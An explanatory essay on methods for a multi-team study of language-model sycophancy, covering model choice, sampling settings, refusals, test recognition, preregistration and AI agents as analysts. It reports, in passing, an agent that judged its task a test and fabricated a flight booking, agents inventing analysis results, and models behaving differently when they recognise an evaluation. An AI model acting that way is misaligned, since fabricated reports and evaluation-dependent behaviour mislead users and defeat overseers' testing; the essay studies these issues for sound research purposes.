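*Strangers to Themselves*, which tests whether language models can predict their own behaviour, gives an unusually full record of the models it used. In its sycophancy test, models answered exam questions from 57 subjects, and a simulated user then insisted on a different option. The researchers measured how often each model gave up a correct answer in each subject, and asked the model to predict those rates. They did the same for eight other tests, including ones on lying under pressure and demographic bias.

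The models predicted their own behaviour poorly. Averaged over the tests, the correlation between their predictions and the measured rates was 0.04 when they saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. They did about as well (0.28) when they saw the questions and were asked what AI agents in general would do. Coordinators therefore can't save queries by asking models how sycophantic they are.

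The study covers nine models. It tests three of them at two reasoning settings and treats each setting as a separate subject. For each subject, it reports the reasoning setting and the model identifier that the researchers sent to the provider. The researchers treat their released measurements as the reference because a company may change its model, and a later rerun could then give different numbers even if the original ones were correct.

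Even this record has gaps. Identifiers such as "anthropic/claude-sonnet-5" carry no date, so the company could update the model behind the name. The paper gives the query period only as June to August 2026, so a reader couldn't tell whether a model changed in July. The requests went through OpenRouter, which passes them to whichever company hosts the model. Coordinators can keep a better record by storing the time, the host and the full text of every answer, along with any version string the provider returns.

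### What joint testers had to agree on

Government AI safety institutes have tested the same models together several times, and their reports show which choices make results differ when testers don't agree on them beforehand. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, in the late-2024 exercise, Singapore's score on a mathematics test rose from 89.9% to 96.2% once the institutes had aligned their answer extraction and token limits. Britain and the United States scored 94.8% and 96.4%. On a reading test, the institutes wrote their own prompts, and the scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 out of 100. A many-designs study should eliminate differences caused by settings such as answer extraction and token limits, and measure those caused by design choices such as prompt wording.

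*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how an institute in Singapore and one in South Korea tested whether AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, mishandle private data in twelve everyday tasks. Both institutes used the same three models, tasks, scoring criteria and judge model, and ran each task ten times per model, but they deliberately built their own software.

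| | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each run | 60 steps | 150 messages |
| Tools | Simulated or local | Live or local |
| Simulated user | Talks to the agent directly | Replies when the agent calls a tool |
| Runs excluded for reaching the limit | 17 of 360 | 0 of 360 |
| Model B: runs fully correct and safe, Singapore's tasks | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model A: correctness criteria met, Korea's tasks | 86.4% | 90.2% |
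| Model B: correctness criteria met, Korea's tasks | 93.5% | 84.5% |

The two institutes differed by 23 points on Model B, but were within 5 points in the other five comparisons of fully correct and safe runs. Nearly all of the 23-point gap came from how often Model B did the task correctly, because its runs were fully safe 100% of the time in Singapore and 98.3% in Korea. On Korea's tasks, the institutes also disagreed about whether Model A or Model B was correct more often. The limits, tools and simulated users all differed between the institutes, so nobody can say which of them caused these differences.

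An earlier exercise avoided this problem. For the cybersecurity tests in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), institutes agreed on a baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some external safety filters that would have blocked the tests, but they ran the same Claude models under different settings. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, turned off Claude's extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before answering, for their automated audits. OpenAI (2025) left it on for most of its tests. This was reasonable because neither company was aiming for exact comparisons, but it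 would be a serious flaw in a study that pools results. Anthropic also had to leave out OpenAI's o3-pro because the model required an interface that didn't work well with Anthropic's testing software. Coordinators should check that their software works with each model before they announce which models the study will use.

### Choosing the models

Coordinators can study a fixed list of models that matter in their own right, or sample models to represent a wider class, such as all chatbots on the market. The choice affects whether models should be fixed effects (the only cases of interest) or random effects (draws from a population) in the pooled analysis.

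A fixed list of models is easier to defend than a representative sample, provided that the study draws conclusions only about the listed models. A representative sample is hard to define. Public repositories hold huge numbers of slightly altered copies of the same few models, so a random draw would mostly select models that hardly anyone uses. Weighting the draw by use would require figures that companies rarely publish.

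The reasons for each choice should fit the claim. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) wanted to show that some models can follow rules that contradict familiar language patterns, so one convincing success was enough. They chose GPT-4o and Qwen because they expected both to do well, OLMo because its training is open to inspection, and a Llama model that had only learned to continue text. The goal in the running example is to estimate an average effect, so choosing models that seem likely to agree with users would bias the answer.

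Relatives from one family add less information than their number suggests, because they share training data, methods and often weights. If *n* models fall into families of *m*, and the models' individual deviations correlate at ρ within a family but not between families, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.6, ten models in five pairs are worth about six, and ten models in two families of five are worth about three.

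Even unrelated models can behave alike. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the average behaviour of the other models predicted which subjects a given model would give way on, with a correlation of 0.67. The same correlation was −0.09 in a test of whether models broke an airline's rules under pressure from a customer. The researchers excluded other reasoning settings of the same model from these averages so that they weren't using a model's own behaviour to predict it. The study of stated beliefs should likewise count each model once in the main average, whatever its reasoning settings.

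The list should include both commercial models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Coordinators can store an open-weight model, publish a hash (a short code that changes if the file does) and run the model again years later. However, a study of open-weight models alone would leave out the commercial chatbots that many people use. If the same designs give large effects on both kinds of model, the open-weight results support the commercial results, which others can't repeat.

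It is better to publish a rule for selecting the commercial models when the project starts, and to apply it on the day the designs become final. If the models are named at the start, newer versions may replace them within months. Choosing them later also helps to keep the teams blind to the models.

### Temperature and repeated answers

A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the temperature *T* controls how strongly it favours the highest one. If the model answers with a single word and "yes" scores *d* higher than "no", then

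P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

If the user's stated belief raises *d* by 1, the resulting change in the percentage of yes answers depends on the temperature and the starting value of *d*.

| Temperature | *d* rises from −0.5 to 0.5 | *d* rises from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +24 points | +15 points |
| 0.5 | +46 points | +10 points |
| Close to 0 | +100 points | 0 points |

Two teams with identical prompts could report very different effects because they chose different temperatures. At temperatures near zero, the result depends only on whether the user's statement moves the probability of an answer past 50%.

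Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same answer every time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests arrive at the same moment. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

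Setting every model to the same temperature doesn't make them equally random. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures significantly reduced Model E's success rate but left Model F's largely unchanged (their list of key findings swaps the two names). They suspect this happened because two other settings, which restrict sampling to the more likely tokens, were tighter for Model F. In separate tests of data leaks and fraud, changing the temperature from 0 to 1 made no significant difference to how safely a third model behaved.

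Common practice gives little guidance on which temperature to use. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 1 for all nine of its models, and Zimmerman and colleagues used 0.7 without trying others. For the running example, each developer's default is the most defensible choice, because it applies one rule to every model and stays close to ordinary use. Some commercial reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so for them the default is the only choice.

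Repeated answers reduce the noise from sampling but not the noise from the choice of questions. If the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of ω, and *v* is the average variance of a single answer to a given question, then a design with *q* questions, each asked *k* times per condition, has a standard error of

√((ω² + 2v/k) / q)

With ω = 0.20, *v* = 0.15 and 200 questions, the error is 4.1 points if the coordinators ask each question once, 2.2 if they ask it five times, 1.9 if they ask it ten times and 1.4 with infinitely many repeats. Seah and colleagues similarly found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Asking 1,000 different questions once would take as many queries as asking 200 questions five times, and would reduce the error to 1.8 points.

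Asking each question once per condition is enough to estimate the average across sixty designs. With the invented τ of 8 points, five times as many queries would reduce the standard error of that average only from about 1.2 points to 1.1.

### Length, reasoning, system prompts and tools

A token limit that is too low cuts answers off, and reasoning models may reach it before they give a verdict. But reaching the limit doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder of Seah and colleagues' two benchmarks, yet doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues recommend setting the limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping. Coordinators can find that point for each model with trial questions that aren't part of any design.

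Reasoning effort needs more care because it can change the behaviour under study. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Claude Sonnet 5 refused outright to answer a question about its own record with reasoning off, but answered it with reasoning on. More reasoning isn't always safer, since OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 did worse on tests of scheming with reasoning on than with it off. The main run should use each model's default effort, and any other level should count as a separate condition.

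A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. Bowman and colleagues found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 especially willing to help with harmful requests when the system prompt encouraged them to. They also warn that their results may not apply to ChatGPT, which can add instructions and filters. In the running example, the system prompt is best treated as part of the design. A team may write one if it is the same in both conditions. Otherwise, the models should run without one.

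Tools should stay off, because a model with web search could look up whether the user is right, and the pages it found might differ from one day to the next. The conclusions will then apply only to models answering without tools.

### Refusals and retries

The coordinators should resend requests that fail for technical reasons, such as an overloaded server, but not requests that the model refuses. Retrying until the model answers is much like deleting the refusals, which the standard analysis doesn't allow.

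Deleting refusals can create a false effect. Suppose a model says yes to 40% of questions and no to 60% when the user gives no opinion. When the user states the belief, it still says yes to 40%, but it says no to only 40% and declines the rest. Endorsement then appears to rise from 40% to 50% if the refusals are removed. Mai and colleagues excluded non-committal answers by a rule they had fixed in advance and applied to every model, which prevents researchers from choosing exclusions to suit their results but doesn't prevent this distortion. Refusals can also be very common. OpenAI reports that Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts.

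Software can miss refusals. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), a study of classic psychology experiments on language models, one model often refused to divide points between groups. The software at first classified these refusals as unreadable answers because they contained curly apostrophes and it searched only for straight ones. The refusals turned out to be the main result of that experiment, so people should read a sample of the answers the software can't classify.

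### One setting for all designs or each team's own

If teams choose their own settings, τ will include the effects of those settings as well as those of the designs. If settings alone produce a standard deviation of 4 points, an underlying τ of 8 becomes √(8² + 4²), or 8.9. The larger figure might be a fair guide to how much published tests disagree, since they use different settings too, but it wouldn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the designs.

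Common settings solve this but narrow the result, because the designs might disagree more, or less, at another temperature. They may also suit some designs badly, since a team that asks for long, reflective advice may have good reason to want more reasoning than the default.

The coordinators can do both, as Huber and colleagues did with statistical methods. The main run would use the common settings, and a second run would use each team's preferred settings on the open-weight models, where users control nearly everything. With sixty designs of 200 questions, two conditions and five open-weight models, the second run would need 120,000 more answers. The difference in τ² between the two runs would give a rough estimate of how much teams' settings matter.

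### Models that change during the study

If the coordinators run the designs one after another, an unannounced update to a commercial model will look like a difference between designs. For example, if an update after the first thirty of sixty designs raises every later effect by 10 points, τ will appear to be √(8² + 5²), or 9.4, instead of 8.

Interleaving prevents this. The software puts the questions from all sixty designs in random order and sends the versions of each question consecutively. An update then affects every design about equally. It still shifts the average by 5 points in this example, but it doesn't create a false difference between designs or between conditions.

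Collecting the data in a short window makes it less likely that a model will be updated partway through. With sixty designs, 200 questions and three versions of each question, every model has to complete 36,000 conversations. Over seven days, that is about 214 an hour, which most commercial services should be able to handle.

The coordinators can also watch for updates by asking each model the same 400 questions every day. Even if they treat the answers as independent, comparing two days has 80% power to detect a change of about 10 percentage points in the share of yes answers. Smaller changes could pass unnoticed, so a steady result doesn't prove the model stayed the same.

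Providers usually announce when they will retire a model, so the coordinators should avoid any model scheduled for retirement before they can complete a replication with new questions. If a provider retires a model early, the coordinators should report what they have and not substitute another model, because by then they may know which replacement would give a tidier result.

### Tests a model may recognise

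Language models are trained on text that describes many of the experiments researchers run on them. Bose tested whether this matters by running classic experiments in two versions, one that named the experiment in the system prompt and one that presented it as a routine task.

The clearest result came from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant hears several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in the disguised version, but followed it 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. When Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols, naming the experiment still raised conformity from 0% to 39.2%. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either version.

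Bose tested other effects only on gpt-oss-120B, and they responded differently. Naming the experiment greatly increased the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. It barely affected anchoring. The model showed almost no tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, whatever the prompt said.

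Bose told the model which experiment it was in, so these results don't show that models recognise disguised tests by themselves. The model may have read the experiment's name as an instruction to behave like a typical participant. The disguised conformity test used the textbook line task, yet the model never conformed. Either it didn't recognise the task or recognising it made no difference.

Models sometimes conclude that a situation isn't real. Baek and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't open a flight-booking site, decided that it was in a test environment and made up the reservation. This was rare and occurred in only one of their twelve tasks.

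In the running example, the main danger is that the model may recognise the test more often in one condition than in the other. A question about libraries looks ordinary by itself, but adding "I think they should" may make it look like a sycophancy test. Suppose the true effect is 15 points, but the model recognises the test in a third of the conversations where the user states the belief, and then answers as if the user had said nothing. The measured effect falls to 10 points. A model that acted out the expected result, as gpt-oss-120B may have done, would increase the measured effect instead.

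The coordinators can forbid prompts that name the behaviour or announce a test, but banning every recognisable design would remove most of the well-known tests, and nobody can reliably tell what a model has recognised. After the main run, they can show each model a sample of the conversations, mixed with ordinary ones from outside the study, and ask which look like tests and of what. Asking may make a model suspicious, but its answers about the ordinary conversations will show how often it mistakes them for tests. If the designs that models identify most often also give unusual effects, recognition is a possible explanation, though those designs may differ in other ways too.

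The clause on models and settings would read:

Before the call for designs, coordinators will publish a rule for choosing ten models, five commercial and five open-weight, with at most two from any developer. They will apply it on the day all designs are final, excluding models that do not work with the project's software or that the provider plans to retire within six months. They will use dated versions where these exist, publish a hash of all open weights, and limit their conclusions to the ten models. Each model will run at its developer's default sampling settings and reasoning effort, without tools, and with no system prompt unless the team's design includes one. Coordinators will set each model's token limit high enough that doubling it does not increase the share of complete answers to trial questions. They will run all designs within seven days, in random order, sending the versions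 of each question one after another. They will also ask each model the same 400 questions every day and report any change. They will resend a request only after a technical failure, and never because the model refused, a filter blocked the answer or the answer was cut off. They will store the full text, time, host, settings and version string of every answer, and use these stored answers as the reference for the study's results. If a model becomes unavailable, coordinators will report its partial results and will not replace it. Each team may name its preferred settings, and coordinators will also run its design with them on the open-weight models and report those results separately. Prompts may not name the behaviour under study or say that the conversation is a test. After the main run, coordinators will ask each model to pick out the tests from a mix of study and ordinary conversations,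 and will report how often it identifies each design as a test in each condition.

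## Preregistering the project and each design

A rule for choosing models protects the results only if the coordinators can show that they wrote it before they saw any answers. They can show this by preregistering the study, which means filing a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Huber and colleagues registered their plans, but it is easier to run the whole experiment first and register it afterwards when the subjects are language models.

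Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents. She cites evidence that preregistered psychology studies report smaller effects and more null results than studies that weren't preregistered. This could be because preregistration reduces selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may also choose different questions.

### What a researcher can adjust

Vaccaro lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust until the desired result appears. Some are familiar from human studies, such as dropping outliers or picking a statistical test. Others are specific to models, such as moving an instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, giving one condition a larger token limit, or resending refused requests until the model answers.

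Her anchoring simulation covers a small part of this space. She crossed nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompts (a human persona, an incentive or nothing), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430

For each combination she calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if the estimate moves towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1.

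This range probably exaggerates how far one team could push a well-run study. Each index covers one question on one model, whereas a real study would average over many questions. If the study reports every model, differences between models are a finding rather than a distortion. Vaccaro doesn't state how many answers each index is based on, so some of the extremes may be due to chance. She presents the simulation only as an illustration, but it shows well how a researcher could mislead readers by picking three models from different families that all show anchoring and presenting them as a robustness check.

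*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) provides more systematic evidence from studies in which a model labels texts and a researcher then tests for differences between groups. When there was no true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt still produced a statistically significant one in 94.4% of cases. The coordinators in the running example should therefore register the judge model as carefully as the models under study.

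### The template

Vaccaro asks researchers to give the exact model identifier (such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4"), the sampling settings, the token and retry limits, and the date of access. They must also include every prompt in full.

The pilot history covers how many prompt versions the researchers tried, on which models, and whether the results influenced the hypothesis. The template also has fields for the main outcome, the analysis, and how researchers will handle refusals and malformed answers. If a judge model scores the answers, researchers register its version, its prompt, and what they will do if it refuses or if two judges disagree.

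Researchers can leave a decision open if they register the rule for making it. In Vaccaro's example, they add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%. A team in the running example might need a similar rule, because if a model already endorses 95% of the beliefs when the user doesn't state them, the user's statement can raise that figure by at most 5 points. The team could register a backup set of questions and use it if the coordinators' test model endorses more than 90% without the statement. Because this rule doesn't depend on results from the condition in which the user states the belief, the team can't use it to select questions that show a large effect.

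Finally, researchers confirm that data collection has not begun and say where they will archive the inputs and outputs. Anyone planning a robustness check must list every variant in advance and report them all.

### Is registration worth the trouble?

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, doubted that preregistration would work for experiments on models. He argued that registries work because experiments are expensive, and that the benefit is hard to see when a run costs "$1 and 30 seconds". He preferred experiments that anyone could rerun at the push of a button. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can search through many versions while leaving no record. She compares it to registering meta-analyses, which researchers now widely endorse even though the pooled studies already exist.

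She is right that registration is needed, but Horton's point about incentives still holds. Running an experiment before registering it wastes a lot of money with human subjects but only a dollar with a model. Researchers do accept registration for meta-analyses, where the situation is similar, though it may not work very well there. Horton's alternative is no better, because rerunning a hand-picked prompt reproduces the hand-picked result.

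The February 2026 revision of Horton's paper no longer contains the remark. Horton, Filippas and Manning now acknowledge that researchers can try prompts until one works, and recommend publishing the code and showing results for many variations of the prompt. They also use models mainly to generate ideas about people, which human data can later confirm or refute. A study of sycophancy has no such later check, because it measures the behaviour of the models themselves.

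Another objection is that researchers can explore in private and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro's answer is the pilot history, which a dishonest researcher would have to falsify. But even an honest history doesn't remove the bias. In the earlier example, where versions of a design differed with a standard deviation of 5 points, submitting the version with the largest effect out of five raised the effect by about 5.8 points, and choosing from fifteen would raise it by about 8.7. A reader who learns only that the team tried fifteen versions can't tell whether the bias is 8.7 points or zero, because the team may have chosen the clearest wording and ignored the effects. The history therefore needs to include each version's result and the reason for the final choice.

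Researchers can also register many plans privately and reveal only the successful one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo. Such selective disclosure is less of a problem in a many-designs study, because each team can submit only one plan and the coordinators hold them all.

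Vaccaro's reply is most convincing in answering the objection that any single registered specification is arbitrary. She suggests registering a set of specifications and a rule for combining them. A many-designs study does this with specifications written by independent teams, so no single researcher decides which variations to include. The coordinators' common settings and standard scoring rule remain arbitrary, which is a reason to report the teams' preferred settings and scoring rules as well.

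### Two levels of plan

The study needs a registered plan for the whole project as well as one for each design. Without a project plan, the coordinators could shape the main result by deciding, after the data are in, whether to use the teams' scoring rules or the standard one, or whether to include designs with low ratings. Five yes-or-no decisions of this kind allow 32 ways to calculate the main result.

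| | Project plan | Design plan |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Selection rule, then exact versions and settings | Preferred settings, if any |
| Prompts | Software that creates the conditions | Full template, all 200 questions and any system prompt |
| Pilot history | Coordinators' trial runs | Every version tried, with its model, result and reason for keeping or dropping it |
| Scoring | Standard rule, judge model and its prompt | Team's own rule and judge model, if any |
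| Exclusions | None in the standard analysis | Exclusions in the team's own analysis |
| Decision rules | Draw, reserves and replacements | When to use backup questions |
| Analysis | Formulas for the average effect and τ, and planned comparisons between designs | Team's estimate of its own effect |
| Records | Every answer from the main run | Every answer from the pilots |

The coordinators should freeze the plans in this order:

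1. Before the call for designs, they register the project plan, including the standard analysis and the rule for choosing models.
2. Teams develop their designs and submit their plans under seal.
3. The coordinators check the designs, make the draw and let teams repair technical faults.
4. They freeze all the design plans on the same day, then apply the rule for choosing models.
5. They complete the project plan with the model versions, the token limits, the judge model's tested prompt and the labels for each design.
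6. Raters and forecasters record their judgements, and then data collection begins.

The coordinators specify the standard analysis before they read the designs, because otherwise they might, even unintentionally, choose an analysis that suits the designs they like. Huber and colleagues specified theirs only after the teams had submitted their designs, so they could have fitted it to the designs, though not to the results.

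### Broken designs and other deviations

Vaccaro accepts departures from a plan if researchers disclose and justify them. Sixty designs will produce many departures, and people will find it easier to justify removing a design once they have seen its result. The project plan should therefore define what counts as a broken design. A simple test is whether the software sent the conversations in the design plan. If it sent something else, such as a conversation with the wrong belief inserted, the coordinators should rerun the design correctly and report both results. If it sent what the team registered, the design should stay in the main analysis, even if the team now regrets the wording.

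Ambiguous plans are harder to handle. A team may plan to count "clear agreement" without saying whether "you may be right" qualifies. PCI Registered Reports, which reviews study plans before data collection, sometimes accepts a procedure with a blinded analyst instead of an exact analysis plan. Similarly, the coordinators could ask someone to settle such questions without seeing which condition an answer came from.

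Some models may give hardly any usable answers to a design. Thomas and colleagues discarded a model's results if more than half its outputs were invalid, and two of their twenty models gave no usable results on one task. The running example's standard analysis instead counts unusable answers as not endorsing the belief, which shrinks the effect. If 60% of answers are unusable in both conditions, an effect of 15 points among the usable answers becomes 6 points overall. The coordinators should keep these cases but also report the pooled result excluding any design-model pair in which most answers were unusable.

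### The piloting problem

A team can run its experiment on a model, register the design the next day, then run it again and get very similar answers. The team can truthfully state at registration that it has not yet collected the study's data, but this gives little assurance that it chose the design without knowing the results. The coordinators can limit this problem by requiring a pilot log, restricting pilots to models outside the study, or running the final designs themselves on models withheld from the teams.

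A pilot log takes little effort to keep and doesn't restrict useful testing. It also lets the coordinators check whether teams tended to submit the version with the largest effect. But it depends on teams being honest and keeping good records. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that reporting checklists have limited effect because researchers fill them in themselves, and a log has the same weakness.

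Teams don't know which models the study will use, so they can't tell which ones to avoid in their pilots. The coordinators can solve this by naming a few pilot models in the call and excluding them from the study. Piloting on different models needn't make the designs much worse. *Strangers to Themselves* chose its question formats on six small models and kept them fixed for the larger ones, and a check found that tuning for each large model would have added little.

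Unfortunately, if good settings carry over between models, so may settings that exaggerate an effect. Suppose the effects of different wordings on the pilot model and on the study's models have the same spread and correlate at ρ. Submitting the largest of five versions then raises the effect on the study's models by about

ρ × 5.8 points

*Strangers to Themselves* reports a correlation of 0.67 between models' sycophancy patterns. If ρ had that value here, the bias would still be 3.9 points. But those patterns concerned exam subjects, not wordings, so the true figure could be quite different.

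Withholding the study's models has a similar limit, since the wordings may carry over to them too. Teams can also guess that the list will include the newest model from each large company, and nothing stops them from secretly piloting on it. Thomas and colleagues prevent this by using a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible model released.

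They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the correct share was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days of someone's meals had fewer calories, and the correct answer should have been the second day about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if its result was at least 3 points above the correct one. On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own test, and 6 of 7 hacks failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

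These failure rates should be compared with a baseline, because most combinations didn't produce a hack on any given model. Counting from the published results, 12% of all usable combinations crossed the threshold on the peer reviews, while 26% of hacks carried over. Choosing a combination because it worked on one model more than doubled its chance of working on the next. On the meals, the figures were 24% and 27%, so choosing this way hardly helped. But with 100 pairs of days, models that guessed at random would cross that threshold 31% of the time, so many of the meal hacks may have been luck. The experiment shows that small distortions often disappear on a new model, but it is weaker evidence about a prompt that a team has tuned to produce a large effect.

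The median wait for an eligible model was about ten days, so waiting for one is practical, but waiting for ten would have taken about five months at the rate in that study. The coordinators could instead run every design on one new model and report that result separately. If the average effect is about the same on the new model, tuning to existing models probably doesn't explain the main result. A smaller effect would be ambiguous, because the new model might just be less sycophantic.

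Keeping pilots small also limits how much a team can raise its effect by choosing among versions. With 20 questions in each condition, the standard error of a version's effect is about 16 points, much larger than the 5-point spread between versions. Choosing the version with the largest pilot effect out of five therefore adds only about 1.8 points to the true effect, even if the pilot model is in the study. But 20 questions are enough to reveal a prompt that a model misunderstands. The pilot questions should be separate from the 200 in the design. The Center for Open Science similarly suggests splitting a dataset so that researchers can explore one part and test on the other.

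No rule can stop secret piloting, but the coordinators can look for its effects. Horton and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten alternative versions of a question about the price of snow shovels to see whether their result held. The coordinators could similarly have a model outside the study reword the user's statement in each design, then compare the effects of the original and reworded statements. If teams have selected their wordings for large effects, the originals should have larger effects on average. With sixty designs of 200 questions, the comparison would need 12,000 extra answers per model, and the average difference would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. However, the reworded statements might also have weaker effects because they are clumsier.

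The three safeguards work best together. The coordinators should run the final designs themselves on withheld models, because this is the only safeguard they can enforce. Named pilot models and a log give honest teams a legitimate way to find broken prompts.

### Public or sealed

A public plan lets anyone check whether the study followed it, and makes it hard to abandon the project quietly. Collins notes in *The preregistration halo* that many preregistrations remain private and others lead nowhere. But publishing the design plans before the study runs would let teams copy one another and let companies adjust their models to the prompts.

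The *Registered Reports Guidelines* already let journal authors register an approved protocol either publicly or under a private embargo that lasts until they submit the paper. The coordinators can also publish a hash of each sealed plan, so that any later change can be detected. They should first add random text, called a salt, to each plan so that nobody can confirm a guess about its contents by hashing the guess.

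A hash doesn't stop someone from sealing many predictions and revealing only the correct one, as *Is there a convenient way to make "sealed" predictions?* points out. The coordinators can prevent this by publishing the number of plans and a hash of each on the day they freeze them, then releasing every plan when data collection ends.

The coordinators should publish most of the project plan at the start, since teams need to know the rules. The exception is the plan for the experiment on how broadly to word the hypothesis, which they should keep sealed until all designs are final.

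The registration clause would read:

Before the call for designs, coordinators will publicly register a project plan with the main question, the rules for admitting designs and choosing models, the standard analysis, and the formulas for the average effect and τ. They will register any second question under seal. The plan will name three pilot models, which the study itself will not use. Teams may pilot only on these models, with at most 20 questions per condition for each version, and may not reuse those questions in the final design. Each team will submit a sealed plan with its complete prompts, questions, scoring rule, analysis and decision rules, and a log of every version it tried, the results, and the reason for its final choice. On the day all designs are final, coordinators will freeze the plans and publish their number and a salted hash of each. Before data collection, they will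 add the model versions, token limits, judge prompt and design labels to the project plan. Only coordinators will run the designs on the study's models. They will also run each design with the user's statement reworded, and all designs on the first eligible model released after the freeze. They will report these two sets of results separately. If the software sends conversations that differ from a team's plan, coordinators will rerun the design correctly and report both results. Otherwise the design will stay in the main analysis. If more than half of a model's answers to a design are unusable, coordinators will report the pooled effect with and without them. Someone who cannot see the conditions will settle any ambiguity in a plan. Coordinators will list every deviation with its date, the reason for it, whether anyone had already seen the results, and its effect on the average and τ. When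 data collection ends, they will publish the plans and pilot logs of all designs in the study, including those that failed.

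## Keeping teams independent when they use AI agents

Sealed plans stop teams from copying one another, but teams that consult the same AI agent may still write similar designs. Three experiments from 2026 show how much agents' work varies when they act as researchers. In all three, the agents analysed existing data rather than designing experiments, so the results concern analytical heterogeneity and are only indirect evidence about how agents would affect τ.

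### Three experiments with AI analysts

Bertran and colleagues had AI agents test one hypothesis on each of three datasets: the red-card data, a trial of AI-assisted programming and an American election survey. They combined four models with five personas (instructions that give an agent a point of view) and ran 4,946 analyses. An AI auditor rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. Agents told to hunt aggressively for support backed the hypothesis more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Auditing narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible, without asking for any particular result, made only a modest difference.

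In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trends in the trading of one stock-market fund, at a total cost of $1,558. They copied the stages of *Non-Standard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), a finance study with 164 human teams. The agents first worked alone, then revised their reports after two other agents reviewed them in writing, and revised again after reading the five top-rated reports. An earlier version of Gao and Xiao's paper, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), gives the interquartile range of the estimates at each stage, in percentage points per year.

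| Trend in | Working alone | After reviews | After top-rated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread (dealers' gross profit from that gap) | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

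After the reviews, 42% of the agents changed what they measured, but the spread of estimates hardly shifted because the changes had no common direction. The top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Gao and Xiao emphasise that, where estimates converged, these reports reduced the spread by 80% to 99% among agents using the same kind of measure. Across all 150 agents, however, the spread fell for three hypotheses, stayed the same for one and rose for two.

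At first, 90 agents measured trading volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of nearly 5%. After reading the top-rated reports, which included both measures, 78 of the 90 switched to shares and 41 of the 60 switched to dollars, but the disagreement remained as wide as before. Gao and Xiao reasonably call this imitation, since neither group had learned of any error in its first measure.

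Agents running different models also tended to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 chose one statistic, and 87 of the 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose another. In a check with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range for volume was 1.7 points instead of 10.7. Someone who used only the OpenAI agents would have thought the volume question had a fairly clear answer.

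*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether an agent's stated beliefs affect its results. One of its four questions was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Among 42 human teams who had analysed the same survey, the average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration researchers differed by 0.028. Agents given matching personas differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. But the agents' gap in statistical significance was about nine times the human one, so the personas didn't reproduce the human disagreement as closely as the 72% suggests.

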